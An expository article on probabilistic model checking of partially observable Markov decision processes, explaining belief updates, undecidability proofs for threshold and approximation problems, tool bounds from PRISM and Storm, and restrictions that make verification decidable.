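# Undecidability and practical tractability in probabilistic model checking of partially observable systems

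## Probabilistic model checking and the question of worst-case limits

Probabilistic model checking analyses systems whose behaviour is partly random, such as communication protocols that toss coins, machines with failing parts or robots with noisy sensors. The user supplies a mathematical model of the system and a precise property, for example that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1. A program called a probabilistic model checker then answers yes or no, or computes the probability up to a stated precision, as Volk, Heck and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026). Unlike simulation, which samples only some of the possible runs, model checking accounts for all of them. In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) list running out of time or memory as another possible outcome besides yes and no.

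Probabilistic model checking is mature for systems in which the decision-maker sees the whole state, but many decision-makers see only part of it. A robot may know its position only from landmarks, and an intruder does not know where the guards are. Some basic questions about such systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them for every model, but model checkers answer them for many particular models.

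### A robot that cannot tell its cells apart

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a grid world of four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a goal in cell 3. At each step, a robot tries to move EAST or WEST. The move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot goes the opposite way. If a wall blocks the movement, the robot stays where it is.

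Suppose first that the robot always tries EAST. No decisions remain, so the model is a Markov chain, which is a set of states, each with fixed probabilities for the next state. From cell 2, for instance, the robot enters the goal with probability 0.9 and slips back to cell 1 with probability 0.1.

If the robot can choose its actions and see which cell it is in, the model becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), with states, actions and known transition probabilities. A policy is the robot's rule for picking its next action. The best policy here chooses EAST in cells 1 and 2 and WEST in cell 4, and it reaches the goal in 1.56 moves on average from a randomly chosen non-goal cell. That number is the value of the MDP, the best result that any policy can achieve or approach. The best result is the highest for a probability or reward, and the lowest for a cost such as the number of moves.

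In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues study, cells 1, 2 and 4 look identical, and the robot recognises only the goal. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The decision-maker sees observations, several states may share one observation, and a policy can use only the observations and actions so far. A robot without memory must now do the same thing in all three cells (unless it picks actions at random). Always going EAST takes 4.53 moves on average, because a robot that starts in cell 4 pushes against the wall for ten moves before it slips into the goal. Always going WEST takes about 70. A robot that repeats the cycle EAST, EAST, WEST needs only 2.35. To follow this cycle it must remember which of three positions in the cycle it has reached, so the rule is a finite-state controller with three memory nodes. (All these averages follow from a few linear equations;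 Kaelbling and colleagues use the robot only to illustrate how its uncertainty changes.)

Memory helps because the past carries information about the present. The belief collects that information in one object: the probability distribution over states, given the observations and actions so far. Bayes' rule updates it after each step. If the robot holds belief *b*, takes action *a* and observes *o*, its new belief in state *s′* is

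b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The sum moves the old probabilities along the transitions, the first factor removes states that do not fit the observation, and the division makes the result add up to 1.

The robot starts with equal belief in the three look-alike cells and goes EAST. Cell 1 then receives a tenth of its own probability, from the case where the robot slips west into the wall, and a tenth of cell 2's, for a total of 0.067. Cell 2 receives 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300 from cell 1. Cell 4 keeps 0.300, and the goal receives the remaining 0.333. Because the robot does not see the goal, it sets that 0.333 to zero and divides the other values by 0.667.

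| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After EAST, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After EAST, no goal in sight | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second EAST, still no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

After two failures the robot is probably in cell 4, so turning WEST on the third move is sensible. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the past that bears on the current state, so nothing else in the robot's history would improve the estimate. One can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new model, the belief MDP, in which the decision-maker sees everything. However, this model is much larger than the original. Four cells give rise to a continuum of possible beliefs, and the robot may be able to reach infinitely many of them.

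### Checking a policy, finding one, and ruling out better ones

People use the word "verification" for three tasks of very different difficulty.

Checking one given policy is the easiest task. A fixed policy leaves no choices open, so a finite-state controller turns the POMDP into a finite Markov chain whose states are pairs of a model state and a memory node. The model checker solves the chain and returns a number, such as the 2.35 moves above. It can also evaluate a policy on an objective other than the one it was designed for. Volk and colleagues take a policy that maximises the chance of winning a children's board game, in which players race a raven to an orchard, and compute the probability that it collects all the cherries before the raven arrives. This probability is 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy designed to collect cherries.

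A search for a good policy produces a controller, and checking that controller gives its value. The optimal value must be at least this good, but the result is no evidence that the controller is optimal, however long the search took.

Proving that no policy does better than some threshold requires a bound that holds for all policies, including those with unlimited memory. A crude bound is easy to find for the robot, because a robot that sees its cell can imitate any robot that does not. No policy for the POMDP can therefore average fewer than 1.56 moves, so the true value lies between 1.56 and 2.35. The distance between the best proven bounds, here 0.79, is called the gap. These two bounds do not settle whether some policy averages fewer than two moves.

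Which task matters depends on whom the policy represents. An engineer designing a controller may need only a good policy and a proof of how good it is. If the policy represents an attacker, finding a good one shows only that the system is at least this vulnerable, and proving safety requires a bound over every policy the attacker might follow. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) addresses this second case, with an intruder in a guarded building as one example. Given a POMDP, a set of bad states and a number λ between 0 and 1, the problem is to decide whether the highest probability of reaching a bad state, over all policies that rely only on observations, is at most λ. The threshold problem is the complementary question of whether some policy achieves a probability above a given number.

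A nine-state example from the same paper shows how the three tasks differ. The best policy without memory reaches a designated state with probability 37/64, about 0.58. A policy that behaves differently on its first step reaches it with probability 23/36, about 0.64. Some policy attains 0.65. No policy attains 0.70, and checking individual policies, however many, could not have proved this.

Bork and colleagues also insist on an undiscounted, unbounded horizon, in which late events count as much as early ones and the number of steps has no limit. Planning research often discounts future rewards, which is reasonable, but in a safety analysis discounting understates the probability of a disaster that happens after many steps.

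Three tools recur in this work. PRISM is a general probabilistic model checker with its own widely used modelling language. For a POMDP, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the value from a finite grid of beliefs. Storm, open source since 2017, also computes both bounds, but independently, so a user can request just one. PAYNT searches for finite-state controllers and uses Storm to evaluate them. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a report on a comparison of such tools, makes clear that PAYNT can show that a controller is good but not that no better one exists.

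### What "hard" means

Computer scientists usually classify a problem by its worst case, which is how much time or memory an algorithm needs on the most difficult input of a given size. An algorithm can perform very badly in the worst case and still be fast on nearly every input people give it.

Three classes of yes-or-no problems come up repeatedly.

- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size).
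- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of the input size.

Each class contains the one before it, and the "complete" problems of a class are its hardest. POMDP problems occur in all three classes. Finding a deterministic controller with a fixed amount of memory is NP-complete, according to *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025). Deciding whether a policy can collect a given total reward within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, and deciding whether a policy can reach a target with probability exactly 1 is EXPTIME-complete. A computer with enough time and memory can solve every instance of these problems.

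No algorithm can correctly answer every instance of an undecidable problem, whatever its resources. Each instance still has a true answer, and an algorithm may well find it. Some undecidable problems are semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever on a "no". The threshold problem for reaching a target is of this type. If some policy reaches the target with probability above the threshold, it already does so within some finite number of steps, and a finite controller can reproduce its choices for that long. A program that tries ever larger controllers will eventually find one that works. If no such policy exists, the program runs forever, and its user cannot tell whether a longer search would succeed.

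### The dispute

One side in the dispute holds that undecidability rules out general guarantees for agents that see only part of their surroundings. The central theorem, which Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues recall in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026), is that no algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target in every POMDP, even to within an error of one third. They add that the bounds from PRISM and Storm are sound but need not converge to this probability.

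Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion about language-model agents that can run programs. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires predicting whether the first program halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. Their model is a Turing machine with tools, not a POMDP, so the result supports the pessimists only by analogy. They find that the problem is PSPACE-complete even with limits on context and running time. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that regulators should limit how many steps an agent takes on its own, because the agent's actions are observable even where the state of an open-ended environment is not.

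The other side replies that worst-case results tell us little about the instances that arise in practice, and often cites SAT solvers, which routinely handle large instances of an NP-complete problem. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* applied a prototype based on PRISM to wireless scheduling, a device that blocks covert channels and a protocol against false denials, among other cases. The paper reports useful results "despite the undecidability", often with precise bounds. Volk and colleagues hide the state of the trees from the players of their orchard game, which makes a POMDP with 22,469 states. They note that POMDP verification is undecidable, then use Storm to compute the best winning probability. The lower and upper bounds agree to all five printed digits, at 0.63135. This is a somewhat easy test, since players can work out what is on the trees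 by keeping count. But the bounds still meet, at 0.65986, when a hidden thief takes some fruit before the game starts and counting no longer suffices.

Neither side disputes the other's facts. The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every POMDP, while the successes are on models that somebody chose. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) describes a "wide gap between theory and practice" and says practical heuristics have had only "some success" in getting around the worst case. The optimists' argument holds only if the systems people want to verify resemble those that tools have already solved, and a system's small size does not guarantee this. In the 2024 tool comparison, PRISM ran out of time or memory on a robot grid of length 4 once the grid of beliefs was sufficiently fine.

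## What the undecidability theorem rules out

The dispute centres on a 1999 theorem. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem with uncertain outcomes, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. They also proved undecidability for infinite-horizon POMDPs under several ways of scoring a policy, including total reward (discounted or undiscounted), average reward and avoiding bad states. A journal version followed in 2003.

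How much the undecidability theorem rules out depends on the scoring rule and on whether the goal is to find a good policy or to show that none exists. The proof shows why both matter.

### An agent that sees nothing

Madani and colleagues adapted an older result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. Some states count as accepting, and the acceptance probability of a word is the probability that the automaton is in one of them after the last letter. If π is the starting distribution, M(a) the matrix of transition probabilities for the letter *a*, and f a vector with 1 for each accepting state and 0 for the others, the word a₁a₂…aₘ has acceptance probability

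πᵀ · M(a₁) · M(a₂) ⋯ M(aₘ) · f.

The emptiness problem asks whether any word pushes this number above a threshold λ.

Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, describes these automata as POMDPs with a blind controller. The letters are the actions, and every state gives the same observation. The controller therefore learns nothing as it acts, and its policy is a fixed sequence of actions, which is a word. Choosing between words at random does not help, because the result is an average over words and cannot exceed the best of them. To turn acceptance into reaching a target, one adds an action "stop" that sends every accepting state to the target and every other state to a dead end. Some policy then reaches the target with probability above λ exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ. An algorithm that decides whether a POMDP has such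 a policy would therefore also solve the emptiness problem.

No algorithm solves the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata. According to Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (2024), Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved this in 1969, although the literature usually credits a 1971 book by Azaria Paz that reproduces their proof.

An algorithm for all POMDPs would have to handle blind agents, since they are a special case. But real agents are not usually blind, and the proof does not show whether models with informative observations are easier. Some of them are, as the next section explains.

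### Storing a string of bits in a probability

The difficulty starts with an automaton that Michael Rabin described in 1963. It has two states, 0 and 1, and reads a string of bits. When it reads a bit *x*, it stays where it is if it is already in state *x*, and otherwise moves to state *x* with probability 1/2. If *p* is the probability of being in state 1 before reading *x*, the probability afterwards is (*p* + *x*)/2.

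Starting from *p* = 0, the bits 1, 0, 1 give 1/2, 1/4 and 5/8, which in binary are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.101. Each new bit appears directly after the point and shifts the older bits one place to the right. A blind agent's belief, which is just *p*, therefore records everything the automaton has read, even though the automaton has only two states and could not store the string itself.

Different words of length *n* give different values of *p*, so a model with two states can produce 2ⁿ beliefs after *n* steps. After 20 steps, that is more than a million beliefs.

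A large number of beliefs does not by itself make a problem undecidable. The words that this automaton is most likely to accept are easy to find, since *n* ones in a row give an acceptance probability of 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Volker Claus showed in 1981 that an algorithm can solve the emptiness problem for every two-state automaton (cited in Rote, 2024, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*). The proof of undecidability also needs a hard question about the stored strings.

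### Comparing two strings

The Post correspondence problem is to determine whether a given list of pairs of strings has a solution. A solution is a sequence of pairs from the list, in any order and with repeats allowed, for which the left-hand strings joined together equal the right-hand strings joined together. For example, the pairs A = (1, 101) and B = (011, 1) have the solution A, B, because 1 followed by 011 and 101 followed by 1 both give 1011. No algorithm can determine for every list whether a solution exists, even if the lists have only five pairs.

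The POMDP built from such a list has one action for each pair and runs two copies of the bit-storing automaton side by side. Each action puts the pair's left-hand string in front of the bits stored in one copy and its right-hand string in front of those in the other. The agent therefore has to choose the pairs of a solution in reverse order, B before A.

| | Left-hand strings | Right-hand strings |
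|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After B | 0.011 = 3/8 | 0.1 = 1/2 |
| After A | 0.1011 = 11/16 | 0.1011 = 11/16 |

Write φ and ψ for the two probabilities. The list has a solution exactly when some sequence of actions makes φ equal to ψ. (Strings that end in 0 need a small correction, because 0.1 and 0.10 are the same number.)

What remains is to build an automaton whose acceptance probability is highest when φ = ψ. In the version that Rote presents, a hidden random draw at the start selects one of three machines. With probability 1/2, the draw selects a machine that runs both automata and accepts if both end in state 1, which happens with probability φψ. With probability 1/4, it selects a machine that runs two independent copies of the left-hand automaton and accepts unless both end in state 1. The remaining machine does the same for the right-hand strings. The total acceptance probability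 is

½φψ + ¼(1 − φ²) + ¼(1 − ψ²) = ½ − ¼(φ − ψ)².

This equals 1/2 if the strings match and is lower otherwise. Playing A before B, for example, gives φ = 7/16 and ψ = 13/16, and an acceptance probability of about 0.465. An algorithm that could tell whether any word reaches 1/2 would solve the Post correspondence problem, so no such algorithm exists. To get from "at least 1/2" to "above", Nasu and Honda added a further chance of acceptance, too small to lift a wrong answer over the threshold. (The short proof in Fijalkow's article passes over this step with an argument that Rote shows to be invalid, but Nasu and Honda's adjustment fills the gap.)

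The problem is undecidable even for small automata. In the paper on fixed automata, Rote constructs one with seven states in which only the starting distribution varies. No algorithm can decide, for every starting distribution, whether some word has an acceptance probability above 1/7. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard a model is to analyse.

### Finding a policy and excluding one

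The search through ever larger finite-state controllers, described earlier, eventually confirms every "yes" answer to the threshold problem for reaching a target. Checking each controller takes time polynomial in its size and the size of the POMDP (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*).

The search also works for avoiding bad states for ever, though this is less obvious because no finite run can show that the system will always stay safe. Chakraborty and colleagues, who introduce the CPLUS method for finding controllers, prove that if some policy stays safe for ever with probability above α, then some finite-state controller does too. The controller copies the policy for a limited number of steps and then switches to a rule that is certain to be safe.

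The proof relies on a lemma that is not quite correct as stated. According to the lemma, a run that stays safe for ever reaches, with probability 1, a belief from which certain safety is possible. Suppose that the system is in one of two states that look alike. One is harmless for ever. The other is dangerous, and each step from it leads back to itself, to the harmless state or to an unsafe state, with probability 1/3 each. Every safe step lowers the probability that the controller assigns to the dangerous state, but never to zero, so the controller is never certain of being safe. The theorem still holds in general, because the controller can switch policies once safety is nearly certain. If it waits long enough, the remaining risk is smaller than the margin by which the original policy exceeds α.

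A similar result holds for the average reward per step over an endless run. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) shows that finite-memory policies come arbitrarily close to the best value, and that the decision problem is among the hardest semi-decidable problems.

The strict threshold matters because, in the two-state automaton, a long enough run of ones exceeds any given threshold below 1, but no finite word reaches 1. A search could therefore run forever without finding a word that shows the value to be 1.

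No program can confirm every true statement that no policy beats the threshold without also confirming false ones. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for a good policy, and one of the two would always succeed. Together they would decide the threshold problem, which is impossible. So for every verifier that never confirms a false statement, there is a model in which no policy beats the threshold but the verifier never confirms this. Adding that model to the verifier by hand still leaves other models unconfirmed, because the same argument applies to the extended verifier.

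A guarantee against every possible attacker, such as the intruder in the example of Bork and colleagues, is exactly such a statement.

An algorithm also cannot work out in advance how long to search. If it could compute from a model the largest controller worth trying, checking every controller up to that size would decide whether a successful one exists, which the theorem rules out. So for any computable limit on controller size, there are models whose smallest successful controller exceeds it.

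### Are only borderline cases hard?

A natural objection is that all this concerns very fine distinctions. In the string-matching automaton, a near miss falls short of 1/2 by (φ − ψ)²/4, which is at most about 10⁻⁶⁰ if the two strings first differ at the hundredth bit. An engineer who wants a failure probability below 0.1 does not care about a difference that small.

The reply does not cover every proof of undecidability. For any small ε, *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 2005), the full version of a 1989 paper, constructs automata that are guaranteed either to accept some word with probability at least 1 − ε or to accept every word with probability below ε. No algorithm can tell which of the two holds.

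The automaton in the proof reads a word that is supposed to be the complete record of a halting run of a two-counter machine. Such a machine has a fixed program and two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, given enough time, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they halt. An automaton with finitely many states can check that the record has the right format and follows the program. However, it cannot count arbitrarily high, so it cannot directly check that each counter has the right value from one step to the next.

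The automaton uses a game of chance to check whether two counters are equal. Suppose it reads *i* copies of the letter *a* and then *j* copies of *b*. Two players, Double and Sum, each get two attempts at flipping only heads, and a player succeeds if either attempt does. Double flips two coins for every *a* in one attempt and two coins for every *b* in the other. Sum flips one coin for every letter in each attempt. If i = j, all four attempts use the same number of coins, so the players are equally likely to succeed. If i = 5 and j = 17, Double's shorter attempt needs only 10 heads, while each of Sum's needs 22, so Double is at least 2¹¹ times as likely to succeed. The automaton only has to store which attempts have failed and the difference between *i* and *j* modulo 12, which reveals any difference that is not a multiple of 12.

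The automaton plays this game for every pair of counter values in the record that ought to agree. It casts a vote for "correct" if Sum wins every game and a vote for "incorrect" if Double wins every game. Otherwise it casts no vote. The word repeats the record many times. In the version in Rote's survey, the automaton accepts at the first vote for "correct", unless ten votes for "incorrect" come first. If the record is genuine, the two votes are equally likely, and the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99, given enough repetitions. If the machine never halts, every record contains an error, so votes for "incorrect" are at least 2¹¹ times as likely as votes for "correct", and the automaton accepts each word with probability at most 0.01.

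No algorithm can always tell whether a POMDP's best probability of reaching a target is above 0.99 or at most 0.01, even when one of the two is guaranteed. An algorithm that approximated this probability to within one third in every POMDP could tell, so no such algorithm exists. The same argument works for any fixed error below one half.

A wide margin between the possible acceptance probabilities does not make the problem decidable, even when the model is small. Rote obtains automata with 15 states in which the best acceptance probability is either arbitrarily close to 1 or below any bound chosen in advance. The method, which Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj published in 2010, magnifies small differences in acceptance probability. Suppose that an automaton accepts some word with probability 0.51. A larger automaton runs it on that word in rounds of 100 runs. At the start of each round,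 a hidden coin flip selects one of two rules, either to accept if all 100 runs accept or to reject if all 100 runs reject. If the selected rule's condition is not met, the next round begins. The odds of accepting rather than rejecting are (0.51/0.49)¹⁰⁰, or about 55 to 1, and more runs per round increase them without limit. If no word has an acceptance probability above 0.5, the odds never favour acceptance. Fijalkow's article uses the same idea to show that no algorithm can separate automata of value 1 from those of value at most 1/2, even if it may give any answer, or none, for the values in between.

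These constructions are artificial in that they need extremely long running times. With 100 runs per round, the chance that a given round ends in a decision is about 3 in 10³⁰. For the proof by Condon and Lipton, Rote estimates that a record of *m* steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions, or roughly 10⁶¹ for a computation of ten steps. The policy itself can be short, since a controller can loop through the record, but it succeeds only because an unlimited horizon gives extremely rare events time to happen.

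### Why upper bounds cannot always converge

Searching through finite-state controllers also gives lower bounds on the value. When the objective is to reach a target, the best bound found so far converges to the true value on every model, though possibly very slowly.

No method can also produce upper bounds that converge to the value on every model. If one did, we could run it alongside the search on any automaton from Condon and Lipton's proof. Eventually the lower bound would rise above 1/2 or the upper bound would fall below it. This would determine which of the two cases holds, which no algorithm can do in general.

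The remaining gap between the bounds can be almost as wide as possible. If the value is above 0.99, the search alone will eventually prove it. An upper bound that always dropped below 0.99 when the value was at most 0.01 would therefore be enough to tell these two cases apart, which the theorem rules out. So for every method that produces only valid upper bounds, there is a model in which the best attacker succeeds at most 1% of the time, but the method never proves that attackers succeed less than 99% of the time, however long it runs. The bounds that PRISM and Storm compute (by methods described in a later section) can meet on particular models, as they did in the orchard game, but no improvement to the tools will make them meet on all models.

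This argument applies to the highest probability of reaching a state, which is the relevant quantity when an attacker chooses the policy. The problem is milder when a controller chooses the policy and tries to stay out of bad states for ever. The highest probability with which any policy stays safe for *n* steps is computable, because there are only finitely many ways to act for *n* steps. It is an upper bound on the probability of staying safe for ever, and it converges to the highest such probability as *n* grows. To prove convergence, take an optimal policy for each *n*. With finitely many actions and observations, infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first step, infinitely many of those must also agree on the second, and so on. The policy that follows these shared choices stays safe for ever with at least the limiting probability.

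By a theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues, finite-state controllers give lower bounds that also converge to the best probability of staying safe. Given enough time, one can therefore approximate this probability as closely as one likes, but whether it meets an exact threshold remains undecidable. Undecidability is thus a greater obstacle to proving that no attacker can succeed than to designing a controller that avoids accidents.

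### Discounting and limited horizons

Discounting also makes approximation possible. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and R, and that a reward *t* steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, with γ below 1. All the rewards after the first H steps together are worth at most

γᴴ · R / (1 − γ).

One can therefore find the best policy for the first H steps and ignore later steps. The total reward of this policy is a lower bound on the value, and adding the expression above gives an upper bound. With γ = 0.95 and R = 1, an error of at most 0.01 requires 0.95ᴴ ≤ 0.0005, so H must be at least 149. The minimum H rises to 917 with γ = 0.99 and to 11,508 with γ = 0.999.

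Madani and colleagues proved that the exact threshold question is still undecidable with discounting. But the reply about borderline cases is correct here. If the value differs from the threshold, computing to a long enough horizon shows which side it is on, so the computation runs forever only when the two are exactly equal. Madani and colleagues also write that their results apply to the corresponding approximation problems. This cannot be true of approximating discounted rewards to within a fixed error, because the calculation above is an algorithm for doing that.

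The algorithm may still be too slow to use. A blind agent with two actions has 2¹⁴⁹ possible plans for 149 steps, or about 7 × 10⁴⁴. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning for a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. A program can explore the tree of possible actions and observations one branch at a time, so it needs little memory, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the horizon. Settling for a nearly optimal policy does not generally help. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for some versions of the problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. For other versions, such an algorithm could exist only if complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different were equal, such as P (the class of problems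 solvable in polynomial time) and PSPACE.

Discounting also changes the safety problem being solved, because later disasters count for less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a disaster at step 100 has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so a policy that is certain to cause a disaster at that step scores about the same as one with a 0.6% chance of causing it immediately. Bork and colleagues conclude that methods based on discounting, finite horizons or finite memory may find policies that are almost optimal in the undiscounted problem, but cannot prove that no better policy exists.

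If a system runs for only a limited time, a finite horizon is the right model and the undecidability disappears. Otherwise, for an attacker trying to reach a target, the discounted value rises towards the true probability as γ approaches 1. However, no algorithm can compute for every model how close γ must be to 1 for a given accuracy, because such an algorithm would make it possible to approximate the undiscounted value, which is impossible in general.

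## Restrictions that make the problem decidable

The undecidability proofs rely on a question about a probability, beliefs that can store unlimited information, and a controller with unlimited memory. Without one of these features, an algorithm may exist, as in the earlier cases of discounting and limited horizons. The other main restrictions concern the question, the model or the policy.

### Asking only for certainty

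Suppose that the question is whether some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1. The numbers in a belief then stop mattering, and only the set of states with positive probability counts. This set is the belief support. After action *a* and observation *o*, a support B becomes

B′ = {s′ : s′ looks like o, and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B}.

A finite model has finitely many supports. If the corridor robot keeps going EAST, its belief never repeats, but its support remains {1, 2, 4} until it sees the goal.

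In the tiger problem, a standard POMDP example, a tiger waits behind the left or the right door, and the agent can listen or open a door. Suppose listening gives a hint that is right with probability 0.85. Both hints are possible wherever the tiger is, so the support stays {left, right} however long the agent listens. Opening a door changes the support to {safe} or {dead}.

The standard algorithm works by elimination:

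1. Discard every support that contains a state from which the permitted actions cannot lead to the goal.
2. Forbid every action that might lead from a remaining support to a discarded one.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

If the initial support remains, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 by choosing at random among the permitted actions. Otherwise no policy does. In the tiger problem, the algorithm first discards {dead}. Opening either door from {left, right} could lead to {dead}, so listening is the only action still permitted there. Listening alone never reaches safety, so the algorithm also discards {left, right}, which is the initial support, and no policy reaches safety with probability 1.

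Step 1 must check each state in a support separately. Suppose an agent is in one of two look-alike rooms, and only one has an exit, which opens with probability 1/2 at each try. An analysis of supports alone would imply that the agent eventually gets out, even if it is in the room without an exit. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) give an example of this kind in *Revelations*.

Although the answer for the tiger is "no", the agent can still do well. A lead of four hints for one side makes the odds about 1,000 to 1, and longer leads improve them without limit. The value is therefore 1, although no policy attains it. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* that whether some policy attains probability 1 is decidable in exponential time, but whether the value is 1 is undecidable.

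This method applies to every POMDP because it restricts the question rather than the model. Its drawback is the number of supports. If 20 states share an observation, they form 1,048,575 non-empty supports, and each further state roughly doubles the number. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that some models need a controller of exponential size, even if it can make random choices, so a better algorithm cannot always avoid this growth.

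The answer depends only on which transitions are possible, so an error in an estimated probability does not change it. But a transition into a dead end changes a "yes" to a "no" even if its probability is 10⁻⁹.

### Objectives on endless runs

Many requirements concern long-run behavior. A Büchi objective requires the system to visit certain states infinitely often, and a coBüchi objective requires it to visit certain states only finitely often. A parity objective gives every state a numerical priority and requires the largest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even. Some papers use the smallest instead, which does not affect the table below. Parity objectives cover everything that linear temporal logic, a common specification language in model checking, can express.

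Chatterjee, Chmelík and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give the complexity of deciding whether a suitable policy exists:

| Objective | Probability 1, any policy | Probability 1, finite-state controller | Positive probability, any policy | Positive probability, finite-state controller | Probability at least λ, either kind |
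|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| coBüchi | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Parity | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

The problems in the finite-state columns are decidable because the memory a controller needs has a computable upper bound. If some finite-state controller achieves a coBüchi objective with probability 1 in a model with *n* states, then so does one with at most 2⁶ⁿ memory nodes. This bound proves that an algorithm exists, but for ten states it is about 10¹⁸ nodes, too many to search through. The threshold question in the last column has no computable bound, so it stays undecidable even for finite-state controllers.

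A policy with unlimited memory can meet some objectives that no finite-state controller can. Suppose the tiger game repeats forever, with the tiger placed at random in each round. The agent must open the safe door infinitely often and the tiger's door only finitely often. One policy waits in round *n* until one side leads by *n* hints before opening a door. Its expected number of mistakes over all rounds is below 0.2, so with probability 1 it makes only finitely many. A finite-state controller cannot keep increasing the lead it waits for, so its risk per round does not fall towards zero, and if it keeps opening doors it will make infinitely many mistakes.

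### Handing the search to a SAT solver

Searching only for small policies avoids having to list the supports. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, translate the search for a memoryless policy into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver. Exact probabilities do not matter here either, so a memoryless policy only has to specify which actions are allowed under each observation and can choose among them with equal probability.

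The formula has yes-or-no variables for which actions the policy allows in each state, which states the policy can reach, and which states have a path to the goal of at most *j* steps. Its clauses require that the policy allow the same actions in states that look alike, and that every state it can reach have a path to the goal of at most *k* steps. For the corridor robot, *k* = 2 is enough, because going EAST can reach the goal in two moves from cell 1 and in one move from cells 2 and 4.

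For a fixed number of actions, the number of clauses grows at most with the cube of the number of states. If the formula has no solution even when *k* equals the number of states, no memoryless policy works. An extended formula covers policies with a few memory nodes. As with other searches for controllers, failing to find a policy with a given number of memory nodes does not rule out one with more.

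### Models that reveal their state

Belly and colleagues restrict the model. They call a POMDP weakly revealing if, under every policy, the support shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability 1. A system has this property if it keeps returning to a known starting state and the returns can be observed. A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible transition has a positive probability of producing a signal that identifies the new state. The strong condition implies the weak one.

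Each revelation erases the information stored in the belief, so the agent cannot accumulate it forever, unlike the blind agent in the undecidability proofs.

In Belly and colleagues' version of the tiger problem, listening reveals the tiger's position with probability 0.05, gives a correct hint with probability 0.80, and gives a wrong hint with probability 0.15. The supports {left} and {right} are now reachable, and in each of them one door is certainly safe, so the elimination algorithm keeps {left, right}. The agent listens until it gets the revealing signal, which takes 20 attempts on average, and then opens the door without the tiger.

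In strongly revealing POMDPs, deciding whether some policy achieves a parity objective with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. The same holds in weakly revealing POMDPs for priorities 0, 1 and 2, but the problem is already undecidable for priorities 1, 2 and 3. The endless tiger game illustrates why if the tiger's door has priority 3, the safe door priority 2 and everything else priority 1. The game becomes weakly revealing if rounds can also end at random and return to a visible starting state. But the agent can still collect hints until a round happens to end, so the difficulty remains.

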